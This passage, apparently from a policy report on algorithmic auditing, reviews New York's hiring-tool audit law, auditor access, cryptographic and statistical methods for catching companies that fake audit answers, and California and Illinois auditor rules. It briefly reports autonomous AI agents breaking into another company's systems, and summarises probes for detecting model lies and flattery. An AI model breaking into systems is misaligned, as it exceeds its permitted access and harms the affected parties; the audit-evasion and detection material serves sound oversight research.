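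Despite these weaknesses, some companies described their results in sweeping terms. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", though the published version of the audit did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said that tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool in any respect.

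### Why the counts differ

Published counts range from five companies to 116 audits, mainly because people counted different things at different times. *NYC AI Audit Law*, Fleischer-Black's article for the Cybersecurity Law Report, relied on tips from lawyers and auditors and on the publication's own searches. *Code & conduct*, Groves's 2024 report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, gave a rough total alongside interviews with auditors.

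| Source | Period | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues, first search | To August 2023 | 14 employers and 5 vendors |
| Fleischer-Black | To September 2023 | 5 companies |
| Wright and colleagues, student search | October to November 2023 | 18 of 391 employers, with 13 different reports |
| Groves | June 2023 to January 2024 | About 20 employers |
| Gerchick and colleagues | July 2023 to November 2024 | 31 employers and vendors, 44 reports, 116 audits |

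The first two rows show how much the count depends on the search, since the later search found fewer companies. The totals agree fairly well when counted by organisation, at about 20 in the first months and about 30 a year later. Researchers surely missed some published audits, but even if they missed nine out of ten, only about 300 organisations would have published one, and the city has far more employers than that.

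### The state checks the city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. A summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective".

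The clearest evidence came when New York State auditors repeated the city's review of 32 companies with published audits. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether employers had posted the results properly. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which prepared a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection, so they have a commercial interest in how strictly the city enforces the law.

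The 17 are potential violations, and the state's auditors could not make the final decision on any of them. Still, a gap of 17 to one is too large to explain by disagreements over borderline cases. The department had an enforcement workbook that set out how to examine a company, but its staff did not use it for these decisions. They also did not consult the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

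The department took the 32 companies from lists published by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, so it checked employers that researchers had already found to have posted an audit. Such a check can find a bad audit, but it cannot find an employer that uses a tool without posting an audit. That violation is more serious and may well be more common.

The department relied mostly on complaints to find those employers. The state's auditors tested this by calling 311, the city's information line, and posing as people with a complaint about a hiring tool. Three quarters of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The department's website had no clear instructions for such complaints.

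In June 2025, Mayuga told the city council that the department had received few complaints. She also described roundtables with auditors, businesses and civil rights groups and promised an "education-first approach". But the Comptroller later found that the department had done little outreach and had never examined why complaints were so rare.

In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions, better records of complaints, help from the technology office, and interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate.

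Timko and Schmidt report that the department declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations the state had identified. Those refusals matter more than the promises, because applicants who never learn that a tool scored them won't complain. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the department no power to look for violations on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the department did have that power but rarely used it.

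### Enforcement since the Comptroller's report

The department has since become much more aggressive, though mostly in enforcing other laws. Its new commissioner, Samuel Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In March 2026, he told the city council that the department had carried out 1,230 investigations in the past year (Levine, 2026, *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*). His testimony in May listed settlements with delivery apps and restaurant franchisees, lawsuits over deceptive sales, and money for 77 new posts. He did not mention Local Law 144 or hiring tools on either occasion.

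In August 2026, two lawyers writing in Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still described enforcement of the law as quiet, and warned employers not to assume they were safe. That autumn, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, as The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported. A November note from the law firm WilmerHale, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. It describes a new research and analytics division that could handle complex, data-based investigations.

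The department now has more staff and a commissioner who is inclined to sue, but it is still unclear whether it will use them to regulate hiring tools. One well-publicised fine for a missing audit might improve compliance more than all the guidance so far, because employers would then have to consider a real risk of being fined.

### Why so few audits, and why most ratios pass

Researchers have offered four explanations for New York's audit record. Three mainly explain why there are so few audits: the law covers too few tools, employers decide for themselves whether it applies, and the city hardly enforces it. The fourth is that the tools treat groups roughly equally, which could explain why most of the published ratios are above 0.8, as could selective publication.

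The narrow definition clearly plays a part. An interviewee from the auditing industry told Groves that heavy lobbying by large employment companies had made the law much narrower than originally intended. The definition depends on how much weight an employer gives to a score, so two employers can use the same tool and only one of them needs an audit. Outsiders can't check whether either employer is describing its hiring accurately. Of 26 employers, 23 told the Cornell researchers that the law didn't apply to them, which is consistent with this explanation but could also mean that most of them used no such tools.

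Wright and colleagues calculate a maximum penalty of $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, at $1,500 a day. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.6 could help the plaintiff. An employer with bad results might therefore prefer to risk the fine rather than publish them, especially while enforcement is weak.

Several auditors told Groves and her research partners that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish it. The Cornell researchers also knew of an employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two categories. The employer did not answer when they asked why, and it may simply have stopped using the tool.

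Selective publication can badly distort the record. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 60 get a ratio below 0.8. If the other 40 all publish their audits but only five of the 60 do, then 40 of the 45 published audits, or 89%, show a ratio of at least 0.8, compared with 40% of all the audits.

More than half of the published audits contain at least one ratio that fails the four-fifths rule, so many employers have published results that a lawyer might have told them to hide. Auditors also said in the interviews that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the rule, although 98% of published ratios pass. If they meant that most tools have at least one failing ratio, their estimate is close to what the published audits show. Some employers probably do withhold bad results, but the evidence consists of interviews and one suspicious case, and most of the numbers can be explained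 without it.

Some tools probably do pass. American employers have known about the four-fifths rule for decades, and vendors such as pymetrics tested their models against it before release. None of 116 audits showed a low ratio between men and women. This is hard to explain by concealment alone, because employers willing to publish low ratios by race had no obvious reason to hide low ratios by sex.

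A tool can genuinely pass an audit and still treat people unequally in particular jobs, as the tool that Bommasani and colleagues studied did, and New York's auditors may pool data across jobs and employers. So many ratios pass most likely because developers have tuned their tools to this test and because pooling hides many of the cases where the tools would fail.

The department could find out how much withholding audits matters by asking the 11 known auditors for lists of their clients and comparing the unpublished results with the published ones. It would need legal authority to demand the results, but even a count of unpublished audits would help.

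Groves concludes that the law "resoundingly failed" to create an auditing system that made hiring fairer. Wright and colleagues are more careful, because researchers can't tell whether discrimination has gone up or down without knowing which employers use tools or how those tools behaved before the law. The interviews also revealed some benefits. Auditors now have a standard test, and some companies adopted wider safeguards for AI that they might otherwise have skipped. One interviewee saw the law as a flawed but necessary first attempt.

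### Europe and China

The platforms covered by the European Union's Digital Services Act published their first audits in late November 2024. Ernst & Young audited Facebook and Instagram, KPMG audited TikTok and FTI Consulting audited X. Holistic AI, one of the busiest auditors of hiring tools in New York, audited Wikipedia.

These audits can't be compared directly with New York's, because the auditors judged whether each platform met its legal obligations. The conclusions most relevant to discrimination concern Article 34, the duty to assess systemic risks. An auditor could reach a positive conclusion on that duty without comparing outcomes between groups, or a negative one because the platform's risk assessment was thin, even if its algorithm was fair.

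China has no comparable public record, because none of the Chinese duties requires a company to publish its audit findings. The public can look up companies' filings for their recommendation algorithms, but these show only that the companies have filed.

Enforcement campaigns are more visible. From November 2024 to February 2025, the national internet regulator and three other authorities ran one against common problems with platform algorithms. Its targets included feeds that trap users in a narrow range of content, manipulated rankings, delivery times that put couriers at risk, and higher prices for loyal customers. Platforms first had to examine themselves.

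Such a campaign may change how companies behave, and officials who inspect a platform can see far more than an outside researcher in New York can. But without published selection rates, prices or test results for different groups, outsiders can't check whether couriers or customers were treated more equally afterwards.

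## Can an auditor trust what the company shows?

Most of the evidence in the audits described so far came from the companies being audited. A New York auditor usually works from a file of past applications, but applicants want to know how the tool will treat them. To answer that from the file, the auditor has to assume that the sample resembles the tool's other decisions, that the records come from the tool applicants face, and that the company won't change the tool after the audit. A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error, so 100,000 records from a different tool would produce a very narrow interval without showing how the real tool treats applicants.

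### What each kind of access can prove

| What the auditor gets | What the auditor can conclude | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Records of past decisions | How the people in the records fared, group by group | Whether the records are complete and genuine, and how the tool would treat other people |
| Training data | Whether a group is missing or badly labelled | How the finished model behaves |
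| Training procedure | What the developers told the model to aim for, and which shortcuts they took | How the finished model behaves |
| The model's design, without its trained parameters | Which inputs the model uses and how its parts connect | How much weight each input gets |
| Black-box access | How the model answers the auditor's own inputs | Inputs nobody tried, and the developers' reasons |
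| The complete trained model | How the model arrives at its answers, and where targeted attacks make it fail | Whether the public meets the same model |

When the social network X published the design of its recommendation system, it disclosed that about half of the posts in a user's feed come from accounts the user follows. But readers could not tell from the design alone whether the system treats men's and women's posts alike.

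Cen and Alur want auditors to have at least black-box access. They point out that it lets an auditor reuse the same test when the developers change the model's design, and try situations that haven't occurred yet.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors miss too much when they can only query a system and see its outputs. A finite number of queries can reveal a failure but can't rule out others without further assumptions. With only this access, auditors also can't study a model separately from the filters around it.

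With access to the model's internals, an auditor can look for evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. The auditor trains a second model to predict from the chatbot's internal activity whether a user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the second model fails, the chatbot's answers are unlikely to depend on the user's claimed politics. An auditor could similarly test whether a CV scorer's internal activity can be used to predict applicants' sex. But a successful prediction wouldn't prove that the scorer uses that information, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these techniques are imperfect.

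The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since Cen and Alur also say that black-box access isn't always enough. Black-box access is enough to calculate an impact ratio, which depends only on a tool's outputs, but it gives much weaker support for a claim that the tool has no serious hidden flaw.

### More access or more queries?

Goyal and colleagues measured how much extra access helps in three simulated audits. For the first, they trained 1,650 small models, each with a known gap between two groups. They then trained another model, called a probe, to act as the auditor and estimate each gap by querying the audited model. They varied the number of queries from 4 to 100, the size of the probe (their measure of computing power) and how much of the audited model the probe could see.

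With a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and access to the model's inner layers by only 1 to 3 points, which makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs.

In the second audit, the probe tested whether a reported answer really was the model's answer to the query. With only yes-or-no answers, its AUC stayed at about 0.5, no better than guessing, however many queries it had. Adding the numerical score behind each answer raised the AUC by 0.08 on average. Adding the inner layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, and the one nearest the input by another 0.05. With all three, the average AUC was still only about 0.7.

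The third audit looked for lies by four large language models. Without access to inner layers, a probe trained on 3,000 examples reached an AUC of 0.90. With access to one inner layer, 100 examples were enough for 0.92, and 3,000 gave 0.98. But the probes had learned to recognise one kind of lie. With full access and all the training data, they averaged 0.99 on that kind and 0.67 on others.

These numbers are a poor guide to how many queries a real audit needs. The models in the first two audits had only five inputs and learned from invented data, and the researchers could train their probes on more than a thousand models whose correct answers they knew, which a real auditor doesn't have. The pattern is still useful in negotiations. If a company won't reveal its model's internals, a large number of extra queries is a good substitute for measuring a gap between groups, but not for checking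 whether the answers are genuine.

### Searching for the worst-treated group

A computer can easily compare the 14 combined groups in New York's audits. It is much harder to show that a tool treats no group badly, however someone defines the group. With 10 yes-or-no characteristics, a definition can require, exclude or ignore each one, which makes 3^10 = 59,049 definitions. With 20 characteristics, there are about 3.5 billion. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) describes this exponential growth as one reason even detecting such discrimination is computationally hard.

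Navigation software finds the shortest route without trying every route. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), by Michael Kearns and his co-authors, explains why auditors probably can't find a similar shortcut that always works for finding badly treated groups. Suppose a tool advances half of all applicants but only 30% of a certain group. The group's definition is then also a rule that predicts the tool's decisions better than a coin toss. Searching for a badly treated group therefore amounts to searching for a predictive rule in data that no rule fits perfectly, a problem called agnostic learning.

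Kearns and his co-authors proved that auditing an algorithm for fairness across subgroups is equivalent to agnostic learning, so an efficient method for one would give an efficient method for the other. Computer scientists believe that no efficient method exists for agnostic learning, except with the simplest kinds of rules. According to *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026), researchers have made much more progress where the list of groups is short enough to check one by one.

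These results concern the worst case, and real data is often easier. Auditors can train an ordinary machine learning model to look for the group with the largest gap, although it is not guaranteed to find that group. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that this works in practice, and that common methods for repairing unfair models often equalise results for single characteristics but leave substantial gaps for combinations of them. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) describes measures that cover every group formed by combining protected characteristics, such as white women older than 60. An auditor can also fix a set of groups in advance and choose queries that help find the largest gap among them, as in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026). That method also records which group is ahead.

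A search that finds a disadvantaged group is much more informative than one that finds none. If the auditor finds a group of 400 people whom the tool advances half as often as everyone else, it doesn't matter how the auditor found them, as long as the gap appears again among new applicants. Checking new applicants guards against chance findings. If the search finds nothing, the auditor can only report which kinds of groups it covered.

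### Comparing the answers with a second source

A company that can tell when it is being audited can make its system look fairer than it is. Cen and Alur say the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system behaves in practice, but this holds only if the auditor queries the system that the public uses. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, show that a larger audit sample further limits how unfair a system can be after the audit but doesn't rule out unfairness.

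Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues proved in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) that more queries can't solve the problem if all the answers come through an interface that the company set up for the audit. The auditor needs a second source that the company doesn't control or can't tailor to the audit. The most practical one is often the company's ordinary website or app. Researchers who compared TikTok's official data interface with what users saw during the 2024 European elections found significant discrepancies, though discrepancies can have innocent causes, such as technical faults.

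If the two sources should match exactly, as when both return the same public post, one discrepancy is enough to raise suspicion. Usually they don't contain the same information. The audit interface of a hiring tool might have a field for sex, while the public application form contains only a name. The auditor then has to guess the sex from the name and allow for wrong guesses. If the guesses are right 94.2% of the time, an honest company would still produce about seven mismatches in 127 comparisons. The auditor therefore sets the threshold for suspicion high enough that an honest company would exceed it at most 5% of the time.

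The auditor runs this check separately from the fairness test, so a regulator can tell a company whose tool is unfair from one that also misled the auditor. Misleading the auditor may call for a different legal response.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the method on American census data with a simulated company. Its model predicted who had a high income, and its impact ratio for women was only 0.24. When the company falsified just enough answers to pass, an auditor who used 127 of 750 queries for comparisons caught it about 70% of the time. With about 340 comparisons, the auditor caught it almost every time but had fewer queries left to measure fairness. The researchers also give a formula for the number of comparisons needed to reach a chosen level of confidence.

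To rely on that guarantee, the auditor has to trust that the public website treats them like any other visitor and that the error rate of the guesses comes from an independent source, such as a census. A company that could influence that rate could make the check useless.

An auditor who has only the company's records and cannot query the algorithm could still check the records by asking a random sample of applicants what result they received and comparing their answers with them.

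### Hiding which answers count

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, propose an audit in which the company doesn't know which of its answers the auditor will use. For a hiring tool, it would work like this:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a pool of, say, 2,000 applications that resembles the people who normally apply.
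2. The company runs its tool on all of them and sends the auditor a digest, a short code calculated from the complete table of results. The auditor can later use the digest to check that the company hasn't changed any result.
3. The auditor secretly draws 400 applications at random and fetches their results through a technique called private information retrieval. The auditor sends encrypted requests, the company's computer combines them with the whole table, and only the auditor can decrypt the replies. The company doesn't learn which results the auditor read.
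4. The auditor calculates the gap between groups from these 400 results.
5. The sample also contains a few "canaries", applications whose real results the auditor already knows, for instance because someone submitted them through the public website. If the company reports a different result for a canary, the auditor knows that something is wrong.

The company can't concentrate on the 400 applications that count, so to be confident of passing, it would have to falsify answers across the whole pool. That gives the canaries more to catch. The auditor's chance of detecting at least one false answer is

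1 − (1 − q × m/N)^k

where m/N is the share of the pool's answers that the company falsified, k is the number of canaries, and q is the chance that the company fails to recognise a given canary.

The researchers applied the formula to real datasets and a simulated company whose gap was twice the permitted limit. On the COMPAS data, grouped by race, they calculated that the company would falsify 156 of 2,778 answers, or 5.6%. With 50 canaries and q = 0.8, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − 0.8 × 0.056)^50, or about 90%, compared with 68% in an ordinary audit with the same sample size. On credit card data, grouped by sex, hiding the sample raised the chance from 20% to 36%. On a collection of social media posts with a small minority group and a tiny gap, the chance rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

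The number of canaries matters more than the encryption. On the COMPAS data, the hidden sample with only five canaries has a detection rate of 21%, compared with 68% for an ordinary audit with 50.

The improvement also depends on how certain the company wants to be of passing. The figures in all seven tests are for a company that removes the entire gap from its answers, whereas removing half would have been enough in an ordinary audit. This is why the share of false answers roughly doubles. The benefit would be smaller against a company willing to risk an unfavorable random draw.

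The method takes little time to run. Not counting preparation, retrieving from a 1-gibibyte table, far larger than a hiring audit would need, took about 0.12 seconds, and retrieving from an 8-gibibyte table took 3.6 seconds. The company doesn't have to alter its model, but it has to run the model on the larger pool.

The digest proves only that the company did not change the answers it gave, not that the tool in use produced them. Only the canaries link the answers to that tool. The auditor also has to trust that the pool resembles the real applicants.

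### Combining auditors when some may be dishonest

A single auditor may not have enough realistic queries. Hospitals, employers and charities could each contribute some, but they often can't share the underlying records. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which each organization queries the model separately and shares only four counts. These are the number of people it asked about in each of two groups and the number in each group who got a positive result. Adding up all the organizations' counts gives the same gap in positive rates between the groups that a single auditor with all the queries would find.

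An auditor who secretly works for the company can invent counts. Ignoring unusual reports doesn't solve this, because honest auditors' counts can also differ a lot. For example, a hospital in a poor district and one in a rich district may get very different results from the same model.

Biswas and colleagues therefore compare each auditor's new report with their own past ones. In each round of the audit, every auditor draws new queries at random from their own fixed collection, so an honest auditor's results should stay fairly stable. The other auditors calculate how many standard deviations, S, the new counts are from what the earlier ones predict, then multiply the new counts by 1/(1 + S)². A report one standard deviation off gets a quarter of the normal weight, and a report four off gets a twenty-fifth. An auditor's first report gets full weight because there is nothing to compare it with.

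In the main experiment, 20 honest auditors and between 1 and 19 dishonest ones examined a Llama model that guessed people's occupations from their biographies. The researchers used three comparisons between men and women in which the model's true gap was above the permitted five percentage points:

| How the auditors combined their results | Audits that wrongly declared the model fair | Average error in the gap |
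|---|---|---|
| Adding all counts | 97% | 15.8 points |
| Averaging after dropping the extremes | 41% | 9.0 points |
| Taking the median | 24% | 13.5 points |
| Weighting by consistency | 3% | 3.4 points |

Even when 19 of the 39 auditors were dishonest, the new method never passed the model when its true gap was 27 or 15 points. When the gap was 6.3 points, just above the limit, it wrongly passed the model in 20% of runs.

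These results assume that the dishonest auditors don't coordinate, which seems optimistic if the same company recruited them. Somebody also has to approve the auditors and check their identities, so nobody joins under several names. Together, the honest auditors' queries have to represent the people who use the model. The researchers tested only one type of dishonest auditor, so others might be harder to detect.

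The method also assumes that the company can't tell the auditors' queries from ordinary ones and that it answers them honestly. It protects an audit from dishonest participants, but the auditors would need another safeguard against false answers from the company.

### Proving fairness without revealing the model

An auditor can use cryptography to check a company's calculation without seeing the model. The company first commits to its model by publishing a code calculated from the model's parameters. If it later substitutes a different model, the code won't match. The company and the auditor then agree on a dataset and a measure, such as an impact ratio of at least 0.8 on 10,000 applications. The company runs the model, calculates the ratio and produces a zero-knowledge proof, which is data that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else. The auditor checks the proof with a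 computer program. If the true ratio is 0.75, the company has practically no chance of producing a proof that passes, provided the cryptography is sound.

Godinot and colleagues list several proof systems that researchers have built. One from 2023 proves that a company trained a decision tree fairly, one from 2024 is for audits that keep both the model and the data secret, and one from 2025 certifies fairness on the data a model receives while in use. They describe the guarantees as strong, but note that such proofs typically require the company's active cooperation and can take a lot of extra computing. An audit can also run inside secure hardware, but then the auditor has to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

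A company could prove that its committed model is fair but use a different model for applicants on its website. To close this gap, the company would have to prove that each real decision came from the committed model, or the auditor would have to compare a sample of real decisions with that model's answers. The 2025 system narrows the gap by covering data from actual use.

The proof also doesn't check whether the input data is accurate or complete. If someone has left rejected women out of the dataset or recorded the wrong sex for some applicants, the company can produce a valid proof of a misleading ratio. A proof can't make up for a weak measure either, such as New York's scoring rate.

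### What the law requires or allows

None of the laws covered so far requires any of these four methods. New York's rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, and an auditor may go beyond the required calculations by comparing the employer's file with a second source. The city bans the use of inferred data, so any comparison that involves guessing sex from names would have to stay separate from the published ratios.

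The European rules give platforms' auditors and notified bodies more access, but most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves, without an outside auditor. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues criticise both laws for focusing on special audit interfaces without addressing auditors' access to the interfaces the public uses. They also say that regulation doesn't currently support zero-knowledge proofs. A company could presumably offer one as extra evidence, but it wouldn't replace a legally required audit.

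Chinese officials have enough power over recommendation algorithms to compare a company's answers with what users see, but the rules don't require them to.

### Trade secrets and privacy

Companies worry about exposing trade secrets and personal data even to an auditor, and some laws address this concern. Cen and Alur point out that California's privacy law does not require businesses to reveal trade secrets in their risk assessments, and that the Digital Services Act requires auditors to keep what they learn confidential. They consider the training procedure probably the most valuable secret, since it describes how to build the product. Even black-box access carries some risk, because people have used ordinary queries to extract training data and copy a model's abilities.

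While lobbying on the AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Experiments by Goyal and colleagues give it some support for impact ratios, since access to inner layers helped very little. But the experiments also show why an auditor might need that access to check whether the answers are genuine.

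Casper and colleagues answer the secrecy objection by proposing safeguards that other industries already use. Auditors can work at the company's offices, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Contracts and penalties can deter leaks, as they do in financial auditing. Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock version of the model and data, then have the company run the tests on the real ones, so the model never leaves the company's servers. Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor may be a smaller risk than an employee, because AI companies regularly try to hire each other's researchers.

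These are reasonable answers, but some of the technology isn't ready. An interface that lets auditors run any test might also let them reconstruct the model. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest letting a company object to a particular request and have the dispute adjudicated.

A voluntary investigation in 2026 shows how much can depend on who makes that decision. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven pre-agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, according to Goyal and colleagues. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

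## Are the auditors independent and competent?

A company can influence its auditor through money as well as access. In New York, the employer or vendor picks the auditor, pays the bill and decides whom to hire next year. The city forbids other financial ties during the audit, but its rules don't stop the auditor from selling the same client a consulting contract afterwards. Suppose an auditing company earns $20,000 from a yearly audit and hopes for a $100,000 contract to redesign the client's hiring. A harsh report puts both at risk, and the auditor has little to lose from a lenient one because the applicants it could harm aren't clients and will probably never read it.

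A lenient auditor can produce a clean report without falsifying any numbers, by always choosing which groups to compare and which records to pool so that the results favour the client.

### Audit washing

Critics call using a weak audit to gain credibility "audit washing", by analogy with greenwashing. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* points out that the word "audit" in a law may mean a rigorous outside review or only a self-assessment. A company can exploit this by advertising an "audit" that its own staff carried out with a questionnaire.

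Many of the critics are researchers. An essay quoted in NYU Tandon's *The Algorithmic Auditing Trap* warns that audits can become "toothless reputation polishers". *Fairness Audits as Theater*, a 2026 blog post, calls today's fairness audits "legitimation theater" and proposes oversight in which affected communities take part. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023) argues more narrowly that, without standards, it is hard to verify a company's claim that its system has been audited.

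The charge fits less well when an employer publishes only the figures Local Law 144 prescribes, because the employer is obeying the law, however little the figures show. It better fits the New York vendor that cited its audit as a guarantee of unbiased features, since impact ratios can't support that claim. But some New York clients paid for audits and then withheld them, which suggests that auditors don't always please their clients.

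### California's register of auditors

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on who may audit AI, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Neither law requires any company to have an audit, although the article refers to "new audit requirements".

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines this as an audit that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs for its AI to comply with state law.

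The original bill covered only audits required by state statute, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis for legislators. The enacted definition has no such condition, so it may also cover voluntary audits. If an employer hires a consultant to check whether its safeguards for a CV scorer satisfy California's job discrimination rules, the consultant might have to register. A consultant who only calculates impact ratios for an audit under New York City's law probably wouldn't, because that audit concerns another jurisdiction's law.

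To register, an auditor must give the agency:

- a business name and contact details;
- a list of the California laws under which it conducts covered audits;
- any relevant certifications or accreditations;
- a description of itself and its services in at most 500 words;
- its standard operating procedure, including the standards it applies and the basis for any claims it makes about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its methods.

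The auditor may black out trade secrets in the procedure. The agency publishes the information with a registration number and a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The law sets no exam or minimum qualification, so a company could register with a thin procedure and no certificates.

AB 1405 is stricter about the audit itself. The auditor must assign a team that collectively has the necessary expertise, and follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". The report must describe the results and, where appropriate, suggest remedies for faults. It must also disclose what the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in access, which would have helped readers of the New York audits, many of which left out basic facts. But the auditor gives the report to the auditee, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

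Auditors may not have interests or relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, though reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as one. They may not evaluate their own work or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the auditee in the past 12 months. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with the auditee for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting one only while they take part in the audit, so someone could sign a favourable report and apply to the auditee soon afterwards.

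A registered auditor may not stop its employees from reporting its violations to the authorities, or punish them for doing so. The agency may investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general, but the law sets no fines of its own. Licensed accountants who comply with their profession's rules count as meeting the law's requirements on independence and reports, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

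### Verification organisations

SB 813 creates a more selective status, the "independent verification organization", for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements and designation criteria. Applicants must submit evidence of their qualifications, along with the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider at least whether they have enough technical experts, manage conflicts of interest and are free from control by the company they assess.

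The company being assessed may pay the assessing organisation at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. The agency must work out how to suspend or terminate an organisation's designation, considering problems such as misleading reports, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity. Each organisation must report yearly on its methods and on changes in its funding or governance that affect its independence.

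Whether the auditors are independent and competent depends largely on criteria that don't exist yet. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know how the systems work, but their employers have an interest in easy standards. An earlier draft would have created a seven-member commission to publish minimum and advanced safety standards, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Legislators dropped the commission and the standards.

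SB 813 does not require developers or users of AI to hire a verification organisation or undergo a covered audit, nor does it make them liable merely for failing to meet a standard. Their one incentive to take part is that an audit performed under a standard identified through the law is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues over harm from an AI system.

The two laws are aimed mainly at safety. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of SB 813's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the bill as a voluntary framework for assessing safety risks. Neither law's operative provisions mention bias or discrimination. The laws cover bias only indirectly, because "state law" includes the ban on discrimination and an agency could count discrimination among an AI system's risks.

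California's legislators have often tried to require outside audits. In July 2026 the committee listed four bills from which legislators had removed such a requirement, including one on biased AI in health care. A fifth bill, AB 1018, was then still pending in the state senate. It would require outside audits of systems designed or used for consequential decisions about people. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit" and that California's new laws are infrastructure for later audit requirements.

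### Illinois requires an audit from a new profession

Illinois became the first state to require yearly outside audits of large AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028 they must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an auditor to check whether they comply with the plan and with the act's related duties.

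Catastrophic risks are those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in one incident, for example if a model helped someone make a biological weapon. The audit doesn't cover bias, so a developer could pass even if its model consistently rated women's CVs lower than men's.

The act forbids the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids payment that depends on the result. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict note-taking. The lead auditor signs the report, which must name the personnel involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

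The Illinois act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and have demonstrated competence, including experience with experts in the safety of advanced models, but it doesn't require a licence. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, object that the law describes "a profession that does not exist". Accounting firms know how to check a company against its stated controls but lack experience with advanced models. Specialised laboratories understand the models, but they test them rather than certify compliance, and many have research relationships with the developers. Malackowski and Malackowski say the act forbids these relationships. That claim is too strong, because the act bars financial interests, and not every research partnership creates one.

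They support the audit requirement and expect a profession to form around it, as one formed around electrical safety after Underwriters Laboratories opened in Chicago in 1894. They also co-founded a company that sells AI assurance, so they would benefit if this happened. They draw another comparison with the American securities laws of 1933 and 1934, which is less encouraging for Illinois because licensed accountants were already auditing companies when those laws passed.

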